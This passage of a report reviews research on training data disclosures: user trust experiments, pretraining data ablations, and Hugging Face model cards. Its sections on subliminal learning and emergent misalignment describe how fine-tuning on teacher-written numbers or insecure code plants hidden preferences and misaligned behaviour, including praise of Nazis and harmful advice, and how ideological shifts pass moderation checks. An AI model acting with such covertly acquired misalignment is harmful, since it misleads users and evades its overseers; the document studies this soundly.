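The group's latest experiment, reported in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), compared a summary of the training data with a detailed description. It also tested progressive disclosure, which hides the detail until the reader asks for it. The 32 participants reported more trust, a stronger sense of fairness and better understanding after reading the detailed versions. They preferred those versions even though reading them took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce that effort, though participants felt they had learned more with it.

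This result seems to contradict Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument that long disclosures overwhelm people, perhaps because the participants had set time aside to read about training data and had no other forms to read. The detailed versions also took only moderate effort, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale. A much longer document might still have overwhelmed the participants.

It is less clear whether the extra trust was justified. The short and long versions conveyed the same core content, so people trusted a system more because they had read more about it, not because its data was better. This reaction could be reasonable, since a fuller account gives readers more to check and a company with something to hide might avoid writing one. But a company can also write at length about poor data, which would easily mislead readers who take length as a good sign.

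Anik and Bunt (2026) question their own result in a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, because the detailed versions may have led people to overestimate how well they understood the system. Participants read some parts and skipped others, which is consistent with looking for whatever supported their first impressions. The researchers had tried to measure real understanding by asking participants for the system's advantages and disadvantages and scoring the answers for accuracy. This was difficult because participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts.

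The summaries sometimes left people uncertain, which Anik and Bunt regard as a risk because uncertainty could make the system harder to reason about. But uncertainty may be the right response to a short summary, since three sentences about a system's data may not tell users enough to trust it.

### Training data credibility

The Penn State experiments had many more participants and randomly assigned them to different versions. Participants also saw how the system performed, so the researchers could test what happens when a system is described favorably but performs badly.

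Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, recruited 430 people online, leaving out those who did not finish or pay attention. They introduced a website called Emotion Reader AI, which supposedly identified the emotion on a face. Its training set, they said, held nearly 10,000 photographs, and more than 500 volunteers had labelled each one with an emotion such as joy, sadness or anger. No AI was actually involved, as they told participants afterwards. The experiment went through four stages:

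1. Participants learned who did the labelling. Some watched a video of a crowd worker, some saw the labelling tool but could not use it, and the rest labelled three faces themselves.
2. They saw a sample of labelled faces. In one version every label was right, and in the other half were wrong. They then rated the training data.
3. A third of them saw no results from the system. Another third saw it classify two white and two Black faces correctly. The remaining third saw it get both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.
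4. They rated their trust in the system.

At the second stage, participants rated what Chen and Sundar call training data credibility, or how trustworthy users think the training data is. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the data was credible, trustworthy, reliable and dependable, and the four ratings were averaged into a credibility score. The ratings were almost perfectly consistent with one another, so the score seems to capture a single overall impression. That impression may be quite different from what an auditor of the data would find.

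People who saw the accurate labels scored the data 3.15 points higher on a scale that spans six points. That is a huge effect, but the comparison was extreme, since no real developer would display a sample with half of its labels plainly wrong. Chen and Sundar don't know whether people would react to 90% accuracy. Who labelled the data didn't affect the result.

Chen and Sundar divided trust into three parts. Cognitive trust is a judgement that the system is competent and reliable, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is a willingness to act on its advice. They estimated how much the labels changed each kind of trust by way of credibility:

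effect on trust = effect of labels on credibility × change in trust per point of credibility

For cognitive trust, this gives 3.15 × 0.21, or about 0.66 points on a seven-point scale. The effects were larger for affective trust (1.46 points) and behavioural trust (1.97 points). The last term in the formula is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned people to good or bad labels but could not assign their opinions of the data. Someone who tends to think well of technology may have rated both the data and the system highly.

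The results at the third stage changed the picture for cognitive trust. These are the study's estimates for people who had found the data more or less credible:

| Credibility of the data | No results shown | Biased results | Unbiased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 3.53 | 4.61 |
| Medium | 4.87 | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| High | 5.62 | 3.66 | 5.75 |

People who saw no results from the system relied on their opinion of its training data, and those who thought well of the data trusted the system over two points more. When people saw the system misread both Black faces, their trust was low and their opinion of the data made little difference. This makes sense because a wrong answer is more direct evidence about a system than a description of its training data. When the system got all four faces right, people who doubted the data still trusted the system about one point less, which also seems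 sensible because four faces are a very small test.

Among participants who had watched the crowd worker, good labels still raised willingness to use the system (behavioural trust) by 1.39 points after biased results, although they raised cognitive trust by only 0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence*, a Penn State news account, reports that people's desire to use the system did not go down after they saw the bias. The paper's analysis supports a narrower claim, that people who found the data credible remained more willing to use the system than people who did not. Average willingness across the experiment was only 3.06 out of 7, so few participants can have been eager to use the system.

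Chen and Sundar suggest two reasons why the biased results did not cancel the effect of good labels on willingness. People had seen only two mistakes and may have attributed them to chance. They may also have given more weight to the training data, since it comes first and shapes everything the system does. The researchers worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine even when it is obviously wrong.

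The results may have simpler explanations. Nearly 80% of the participants were white, and the biased system had read every white face correctly. Some may have noticed the bias, disapproved of it and still expected the system to work on their own face. The wording of the questions may also have contributed, because the final measure of cognitive trust used only negatively worded items. The study measured behavioural trust only with a questionnaire, and participants did not have to use Emotion Reader AI or pay for it.

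The experiment's results on calibration were mixed. People's judgement of the system's competence responded to its performance, as it should, but their willingness to rely on it still depended partly on a sample of labels that had turned out to be a poor guide to how it treated Black faces. A company selling a biased system could exploit this by displaying its best-labelled data. Chen and Sundar advise designers to "tout the credibility of the labeled data", although Sundar told Penn State that the aim should be to make users think, not to persuade them to trust blindly.

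The method is hard to apply to chatbots. Chen and Sundar note that it suits only supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and works best with pictures whose labels anyone can check. A language model learns mostly from ordinary text, which has no labels to show.

### Racial diversity and imbalances that people miss

Chen and Sundar's *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) tested a different kind of description with 597 participants. Some saw cues that the training data, the labellers, or both were racially diverse. The system then performed with or without racial bias, and some participants were invited to give feedback. Combining these four variables produced 16 versions of the experiment, with roughly 37 people in each.

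Signs of diversity in either the data or the labellers led people to expect a fairer system and were associated with more trust. Chen and Sundar attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a system built on a diverse group will treat everyone fairly. This is a reasonable first guess, because a system trained on few Black faces is likely to classify them poorly. Diverse data removes that cause of bias but not others, such as labellers who more often mark Black faces as angry.

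In their 2023 paper, Chen and Sundar describe an earlier version of this work, from Chen's doctoral research, in which people who expected the system to be fair trusted it more even after seeing biased results. For those people, the training data description raised trust without helping them judge how much trust the system deserved.

According to Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, people who were invited to give feedback on an unbiased system were less inclined to adopt it. White participants in particular took the invitation as a sign that the system was less useful. Adding a comment form to a disclosure might therefore make a sound product look unfinished.

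Users who are told that training data is diverse don't have to interpret the data themselves. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Chen, Sundar and Eunchae Jang, examined whether people could spot a problem by looking at the data. Its three experiments, with 769 participants in total, again used a system that read facial expressions. In one experiment, the happy faces in the training sample were white and the sad ones Black. In another, all the faces were white. The last experiment recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five samples, including all-Black and evenly mixed ones.

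Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants did not notice bias in the training data. Sundar was surprised that they missed the pattern "even when it was staring them in the face". In Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications*, Chen said, for example, that users judged a sample of happy white and unhappy Black faces to be just as biased as a balanced mix. Most participants began to suspect bias only when the system made biased mistakes. Black participants were more likely to see the problem in the data, mainly when the unhappy faces were Black.

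These findings seem to conflict with the Manitoba interviews, in which 12 of the 27 participants said the demographics gave them a clear picture of possible bias. The format probably explains much of the difference. Anik and Bunt gave the Manitoba participants bar charts of race and gender, which made the imbalance explicit, while the Penn State participants had to infer it from rows of photographs. The Manitoba participants also knew that an interviewer would ask them about the data.

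Bar charts would not have revealed every problem either. Suppose a training set has 100 faces, half of them white and half Black, half happy and half sad. Separate charts of race and emotion would both look balanced even if all the happy faces were white and all the sad faces Black. A system trained on those faces could learn to use skin colour as a sign of sadness. Only a table of race by emotion would show the problem, and somebody would have to think of making one.

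Together, these experiments suggest that disclosure could raise trust more readily than it lowers it. People respond to favourable statements such as "our data is diverse" and to obvious faults such as wrong labels, but they are much less likely to notice a subtler fault that nobody has pointed out. Developers write their own disclosures and have little reason to point out such faults, so users will probably trust their systems somewhat too much.

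### Trust in people who use AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people who admit to using AI lose trust. The claim that disclosure reduces trust often comes from this paper, but the experiments tested disclosure of AI use, not of training data. For example, Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Students may suspect such a professor of taking a shortcut, but the result doesn't show what they would think of the grading system if they learned what data it was trained on. Training data disclosures also differ because the companies that publish them have usually been open about selling AI.

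### Participants who have to look

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers showed participants the description and paid them for their time, a method psychologists call forced exposure. This works well for measuring how a description affects people who read it, but it can't measure how many users would read it. The Manitoba participants spent an average of 31 minutes on four descriptions and the questionnaires that followed, or nearly eight minutes per system. The few software shoppers who opened a licence typically spent about half a minute on it.

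Even under these conditions, Anik and Bunt had to drop three of the 30 people recruited for their main study because they did not view all the descriptions. Pilot tests had also shown that people needed some direction on what to do with a description once they opened it. Visitors to a developer's website get no such direction, and they are not paid to take part.

In Chen and Sundar's 2023 experiment, one group could skip the labelling task, an option meant to mimic real life. Everyone in the group did the task anyway, and 96% believed it was compulsory, although the instructions said it was voluntary. People in paid studies tend to do what they think the researcher wants, so such studies are a poor way to learn what people would do on their own.

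A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If people who never open a disclosure are unaffected by it, then

average change in trust = share who read it × change among readers

Trust scores in the Manitoba study differed by 4.5 points between good and flawed data, on a scale from 6 to 42. If two users in every 1,000 read the disclosure, as with software licences, the average change would be 0.002 × 4.5, or 0.009 points, which is too small for any survey to detect. This assumes that a disclosure affects only the people who read it. That may be too strict, since five of the 27 participants trusted the systems more because a description was there. If knowing that a disclosure exists has this effect, it could raise trust among many people who never open one, whatever the document says.

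People who go looking for a disclosure would also differ from the average participant. Many would have a specific concern, and the 2024 study suggests that they would check that point and leave. Others would already strongly trust or distrust AI, and Anik and Bunt found that such participants were less receptive to the descriptions. The effect on real readers could therefore be smaller than in the laboratory. It could also be larger, because someone with a reason to look is more likely to find something that matters to them.

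The interviews suggest that people might look at training data descriptions mainly when the stakes are high. All 27 Manitoba participants wanted descriptions for high-stakes systems such as bail or admissions, but 22 saw no need for them in low-stakes cases such as video recommendations. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, which studied methods for tracing a model's output back to particular training examples, similarly found that users were open to explanations based on training data but did not necessarily prioritize them. A chatbot has both kinds of use, because the same person may use it to choose a film and to ask about a lump in the neck. They will usually have chosen the chatbot long before they ask it a serious question.

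A better test would offer people a working system with a link to its disclosure, record who clicks, and then see whether they rely on the system less when it is likely to be wrong. Neither group has published such an experiment. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of 40 news readers, shows that researchers can measure behavior as well as opinions. It tested notices about the use of AI in writing articles and recorded whether people checked sources and chose to subscribe. Readers checked sources more often after either a one-line or a detailed notice, but only the detailed notice reduced trust and subscriptions, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect of the one-line notice.

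The laboratory results may be a better guide to how professional buyers behave, since they are paid to read documentation and can spend half an hour on it. Anik and Bunt suggested studying whether training data descriptions affect which systems people buy for companies. Their participants were mostly volunteers from sites such as Reddit and Twitter, and the systems they judged were not for sale.

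## What a description of the data can predict about a model

The laboratory volunteers mostly trusted a system less when its training data looked poor. Lower trust helps them only if data that looks poor in a description produces a worse system. Researchers have examined this by training models on data that differs in a single respect and comparing the results. A description predicts a model's knowledge fairly well and its behavior much less well.

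### Dates, languages and sources

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models to measure the effects of choices that developers usually make by intuition. The models were small by today's standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained each model on a version of one public text collection, either C4, a cleaned snapshot of Common Crawl, or the Pile, which combines 22 sources.

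Researchers built versions of C4 that stopped at 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a model on each. They then fine-tuned every model, giving it a shorter second round of training, on news, Twitter and science tasks, and tested it on material from different years. Each year between the original training data and the test material lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same year as the test material. Scores fell more steeply when the test material was newer than the training data, but they also fell when it was older. Models trained on data up to 2022 did worse on material from the Obama years than models trained on older data.

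A user can infer from the date when training data was collected that a model will be weaker on later events, and perhaps slightly weaker on much earlier ones. The date matters less for a chatbot that can search the web. It is also a crude measure of the data's age, since a crawl made in 2022 contains many old pages. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers publish how their data is spread over time.

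The share of each language in the data is harder to interpret. Among the older models that Longpre and colleagues list, 71% of the data for BLOOM was in languages other than English, compared with 4% for Meta's first Llama model. It is reasonable to expect that BLOOM was trained on more text in those languages. But a model with a lower share can still have been trained on more text, since 1% of 10 trillion tokens (100 billion) is more than 20% of 400 billion (80 billion). The experiments covered only English, so they can't show how closely a model's skill in a language follows that language's share of the data.

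Source names can be misleading too. Longpre and colleagues removed one kind of source at a time from the Pile, trained a new model on the rest, and compared its answers to questions in several fields with those of a model trained on the full dataset.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change on academic questions | Change on biomedical questions | Average change, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
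| Common Crawl | 27% | −5.9% | −4.6% | −4.8% |
| PubMed (medical research) | 15% | −1.5% | −5.8% | −1.2% |
| Academic papers | 13% | +2.2% | −0.9% | +0.2% |
| Books | 7% | −1.6% | 0.0% | −2.7% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | +0.9% | +0.2% | −0.3% |

The PubMed row shows what most people would expect, with a model trained without medical papers doing worse on medical questions. The academic row is more surprising, because removing academic papers slightly improved the answers to academic questions, while removing ordinary web pages made them much worse, probably because the web already covers so many academic topics. A student who chose a model because its developer listed academic papers might gain nothing. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each version of the data, so the smaller differences may be noise.

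### Filters and removed topics

Developers often report that they filtered their data for quality or safety, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra. Longpre and colleagues tested both kinds of filter. Their quality filter scored web pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and a few websites. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of C4 raised scores on the question-answering tests by 2.5% on average, despite leaving less training data. It also made the model more likely to produce toxic text, which few readers would expect from the phrase "filtered for quality".

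The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the collection. The model trained on the remaining text produced less toxic text but scored 2.7% lower on the question-answering tests. It was also worse at recognising toxic text, so a company looking for a model to moderate its forum might do better with one whose developer didn't filter out toxic text. Developers also train chatbots to be polite after this stage, so a user can't infer much about how polite a finished chatbot will be from a toxicity filter alone.

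The link between data and behaviour is clearest when a subject is removed from the data altogether. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that knew little about the biology relevant to weapons, using a fairly harmless proxy for the dangerous material. They compiled a list of terms from scientific papers on the subject. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the total. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered collections.

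The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On the biology questions, they scored no better than chance when they could not compare the answer options. Even 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject did not easily restore the knowledge. But when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. A virologist who read that a model's data had been filtered this way could infer that it would know less about some viruses, though web search might provide the missing information.

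O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts appear in only a small part of the data. Tendencies such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a harmful request, don't depend on particular facts. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that several leading developers mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none gave precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Without those details, a user can't tell whether "filtered for safety" means that a model lacks knowledge of a subject or only that it was trained on less toxic text.

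### Subliminal learning

Many developers now train models partly on text that other models have written. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions. They instructed a model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A tendency to give harmful answers also passed through numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed those with unpleasant associations.

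van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. It works as follows:

1. The researchers instruct a model, called the teacher, to love a particular animal or person.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and collect 30,000 replies.
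3. They discard every reply that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, called the student, on those lists. A control student learns from lists that the model wrote without the instruction.
5. They ask both students to name a favourite.

In the most striking case, the students were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, and the teacher's favourite politician was Donald Trump. The student trained on this teacher's numbers named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But the effect was uneven. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and Ministral, a European model, barely changed.

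A one-page summary of the training data would probably have read "10,000 lists of numbers generated by Qwen2.5-7B, filtered for format, no personal data". That description is accurate, but it fits the control student's data equally well. Seeing the full data would not have helped much either. For the panda experiment, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's lists from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

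Ordinary sentences can also carry a preference. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training on the rest raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19 points, and by 18 points even when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer for tigers in a Llama model. Useful skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated requests, and training on its answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27% to 60%.

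Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model fixed. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the background instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the instructions were the same in training and testing, but in only about 13% when the test had no instructions, not far above the original model's 9%.

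Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they fine-tuned whole models, although theirs were far smaller. They also tested the original explanation, which is that the teacher and student start from the same parameters, so imitating the teacher on any task makes the student more like it in other respects. Sharing a starting point greatly increased transfer but wasn't necessary for it. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 points. When their architectures differed, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points.

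Someone reading a disclosure would benefit from knowing which model wrote the synthetic data. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording this and testing that model for unwanted traits. The model's name alone would not have revealed the teacher's love of Trump, because the teacher was ordinary Qwen with an added instruction.

### Emergent misalignment

In subliminal learning the trait is hidden, but Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that data with a visible, narrow fault can change a model's behaviour much more widely. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), their dataset held 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security holes. The users had not asked for the holes, and the answers did not warn of them. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on this data and asked it questions unrelated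 to programming.

Some of the answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. On eight questions that the researchers picked for their interesting results, 20% of answers were misaligned, meaning roughly hostile, deceptive or harmful. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the figure was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the problem also largely disappeared when the same faulty code came with requests that presented it as material for a security course.

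"About 6,000 programming requests with answers in Python" would be a fair one-line summary of the faulty dataset, the secure one and the security course. A developer who knew about the security flaws could mention them, but one who had collected the code from elsewhere might not know. To distinguish all three datasets, the developer would also have to explain what the users had asked for, and few one-page summaries include that much detail.

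Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of the 12 open models they tried, both very large. It also tended to appear late in training. In one run of about 40 steps, the largest model had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 but was not yet measurably misaligned. The same data can produce an aligned or a misaligned model depending on when the developer stops training, and no description of the data would show which.

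Later work has found the effect just as uneven. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. They scored each change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that results were highly sensitive to minor features of the data, such as answer length.

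Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is nevertheless predictable. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to more similar questions, with an average correlation of 0.73. Changing the format of the same content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment. Making such a prediction requires the data itself and a copy of the original model, so the finding supports giving researchers access to training data but offers little to someone reading a summary.

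In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used data with no obvious fault, unlike insecure code, which an inspector could find. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had an AI model answer them in dry academic prose from right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced points of view. The answers were factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

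Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning answers moved its views to the right on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, while fine-tuning it on the left-leaning answers moved them to the left. On leading questions designed to draw out hard-right views, the right-leaning model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 out of 1. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. The description "200 questions and answers on economics" would fit all three datasets, and a summary covering trillions of tokens would probably not list them separately.

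These experiments show that a description can mislead, but not how often that happens in commercial products. Most of the researchers fine-tuned only on the odd data, whereas developers mix many kinds. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions. When they asked the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25%.

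### Descriptions compared with direct tests

The AI company xAI argued in its lawsuit over California's law that consumers care mainly about performance. If so, testing a model seems a more sensible way to choose one than reading a description of its training data. A test measures the finished product, including the effects of everything the developer did after collecting the data. Someone who needs help with Portuguese contracts can paste one into two chatbots and compare the answers, which would be more informative than any list of the languages in the training data.

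Published test scores also have weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a popular four-option biology test, where guessing would score 25%. Tests also go out of date, and Longpre and colleagues warn that an old test can underestimate a new model. Domingues and colleagues found that scores on the usual misalignment questions were a good guide to how much a model had changed overall, but not to what had changed. Of the pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed substantially on at least one specific behaviour, most often deception.

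Testers also find only the problems they think to ask about. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the tester mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. A tester who knew about the fish recipes would have known to try prompts about fishing.

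This is probably the best use of a data description for judging a model's behaviour, and it suits researchers and auditors better than ordinary users. Researchers and auditors can also use the description to check whether test scores are reliable, since a model may have seen the questions in training, as GPT-3 had in some cases.

Some facts about a model's origins have no reliable effect on its answers, so testing can't uncover them. A model trained on licensed copies of a thousand novels could behave exactly like one trained on pirated copies. Users also can't tell from a chatbot's replies whether the people whose messages it was trained on had agreed to this, or whether the workers who labelled its data were fairly paid. Occasionally a model repeats a passage that shows a particular book was in the data, but this doesn't show whether the developer had permission to use it. Anyone who wants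 to choose a model on these grounds has to rely on the developer's account, or on someone who has seen the contracts and the data.

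## Datasheets and model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and datasets, mostly for free. It had 2.67 million public models in February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). People who upload a model can describe it in a model card, but they largely decide how much to write.

Descriptions of training data should be more likely to affect choices on Hugging Face than in most consumer markets. The model card appears on the model's own page, so readers don't have to search for it. Most readers are developers who know what a training set is, and if they dislike one model, they can often download another for free.

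### What developers document

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. It found model cards for 32,111 of them, which it reports as 44.2%, though 32,111 out of 74,970 is 42.8%. Models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections developers had filled in.

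| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers filled in the training section far more often than any other in the table, but they often used it for technical settings. When Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic, they found something about the training data in only 32.7% of the completed training sections. The share of all cards that describe the data is then

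share with a training section × share of those sections that describe the data

or 0.743 × 0.327, about 24%. Since fewer than half of the models had a card, that is roughly one model in ten. The estimate is generous in one way, because a sentence as slight as "Convert all characters to lowercase" counted as describing the data. It also misses developers who described their data in another section.

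For the 100 most downloaded models with cards, the same calculation gives 71%. A developer who uses only well-known models will therefore usually find some information about the data, though perhaps not much. The journal version of the study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, reports that only 20 of those 100 cards had every recommended section.

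Developers rarely disclosed weaknesses in their data in the limitations section of a model card. Only 30.1% of completed limitations sections discussed any, which amounts to about 5% of all cards. Limitations sections also became less common between 2020 and 2022. These omissions matter because the Penn State volunteers mostly overlooked flaws in training data that nobody had pointed out to them.

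*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, but their quality varied widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, compared with 15.4% in the 2022 data. Documentation may have improved, or the 100 cards may have come from better-documented models than usual.

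Even a developer who reads the whole card can miss information that is public elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (2026) audited 26 models that write computer code on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. Existing standards for model and dataset cards cover 14 of those aspects, but for ten of the 14, the fullest disclosure was in technical papers. For example, none of the 26 cards used Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions, although some of the papers discussed emissions. The auditors found most of the extra information by following structured references to the developers' own documents. Someone choosing a model in a hurry might not follow those references, though a researcher comparing models probably would.

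### Adding cards to 42 models

Popular models have fuller cards, but that doesn't show the cards made them popular. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested this more directly by writing cards for models that lacked them.

The researchers chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, all created in 2021 or 2022, with either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked for Hugging Face, wrote the new cards, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November and the other 16 a week later. For comparison, they randomly selected 92 models that met the same conditions and did not change their documentation.

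Some models have thousands of times as many downloads as others, so the researchers divided each model's weekly downloads by its average before the upload. They measured how this figure changed from the three weeks before the upload to the three weeks after, then compared that change with the change for the comparison models. Bian and colleagues similarly compared iPhone apps with their Android versions.

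Downloads of the 26 models that received cards in the first week rose by 2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%), no more than the 2.4% rise for the comparison models. Downloads of the 16 models that received cards the following week rose by 29.0% (interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models had no significant change. Liang and colleagues describe the effect as moderate but give no combined estimate. Weighting the two rises by the number of models gives about 12%, nearly all of it from the 16 models.

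The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect among the 26 models. This isn't very convincing because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the same lull would have affected the comparison models. The two groups received the same treatment a week apart, so the gap between them may well be chance. With only 16 models, a popular tutorial or a large company's new product could noticeably raise the average.

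The researchers added the cards themselves, so a rise in popularity can't have prompted the developers to write them. But the paper describes a random draw only for the comparison models, not for the 42 that received cards. If the researchers tended to pick models that were easier to document or already attracting interest, downloads of those models might have risen anyway.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of describing the training data. A detailed card covers other things, such as how to run the model, and clear instructions alone could increase downloads. It is unclear whether anyone made a better choice, because an average rise in downloads shows only that people used the documented models more. A card that honestly describes a model's faults should put some people off, so good cards might raise downloads of some models and lower those of others.

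The journal version leaves the experiment out of its abstract and moves the results to a supplementary figure. Liang and colleagues call for larger, randomised studies. Their result is based on real downloads, but it is weak evidence that model cards increase use and no evidence about the effect of disclosing training data in particular.

### Popular datasets and full cards

Datasets on Hugging Face can have cards too, which serve much the same purpose as datasheets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) covers all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. More than half had a card, but nearly half of those cards were empty. The 7,433 datasets (30.9%) with any documentation received 95.0% of downloads.

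The most downloaded datasets also had more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% of the cards had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

The most likely explanation is that popularity leads to documentation at least as much as documentation leads to popularity. A team that expects thousands of users has more reason to write a full card, and people who already rely on a dataset may help improve its card. Well-known organisations could also have both more users and more staff to write documentation. Yang and colleagues found that companies completed every section in 34% of their cards, compared with 16% for individual academics. Because just 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, the pattern among the most downloaded datasets reflects the habits of a few creators.

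To estimate how usage instructions affect a dataset's downloads, Yang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a dataset's download rank from the text of its card. When they deleted the instructions from copies of 567 cards, the average predicted rank fell from 0.392 to 0.373, on a scale where 1 is the most downloaded dataset of its month. They describe this as a 1.85% decrease in downloads, but it is a small drop in predicted rank, and actual downloads didn't change. The model had also learned only which words tend to appear on popular cards, so its predictions can't show whether instructions cause more downloads.

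Even complete cards can include little of what a careful user would want to know. In the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, the section on biases, social impact and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text. Yang and colleagues also had five doctoral students with backgrounds in AI score 150 cards from 0 to 5. The cards averaged 2.92 for describing the dataset but 1.21 for explaining how the creators had processed it, which is where a reader would look for details of filtering.

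Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer data and more features. They excluded models that were less than about six months old, were smaller than 300 megabytes, or had fewer than two likes. The likes requirement removed 93% of the models remaining at that point. Among the 66,909 models left, they compared the most downloaded tenth with the bottom 80%. The popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to code and research papers.

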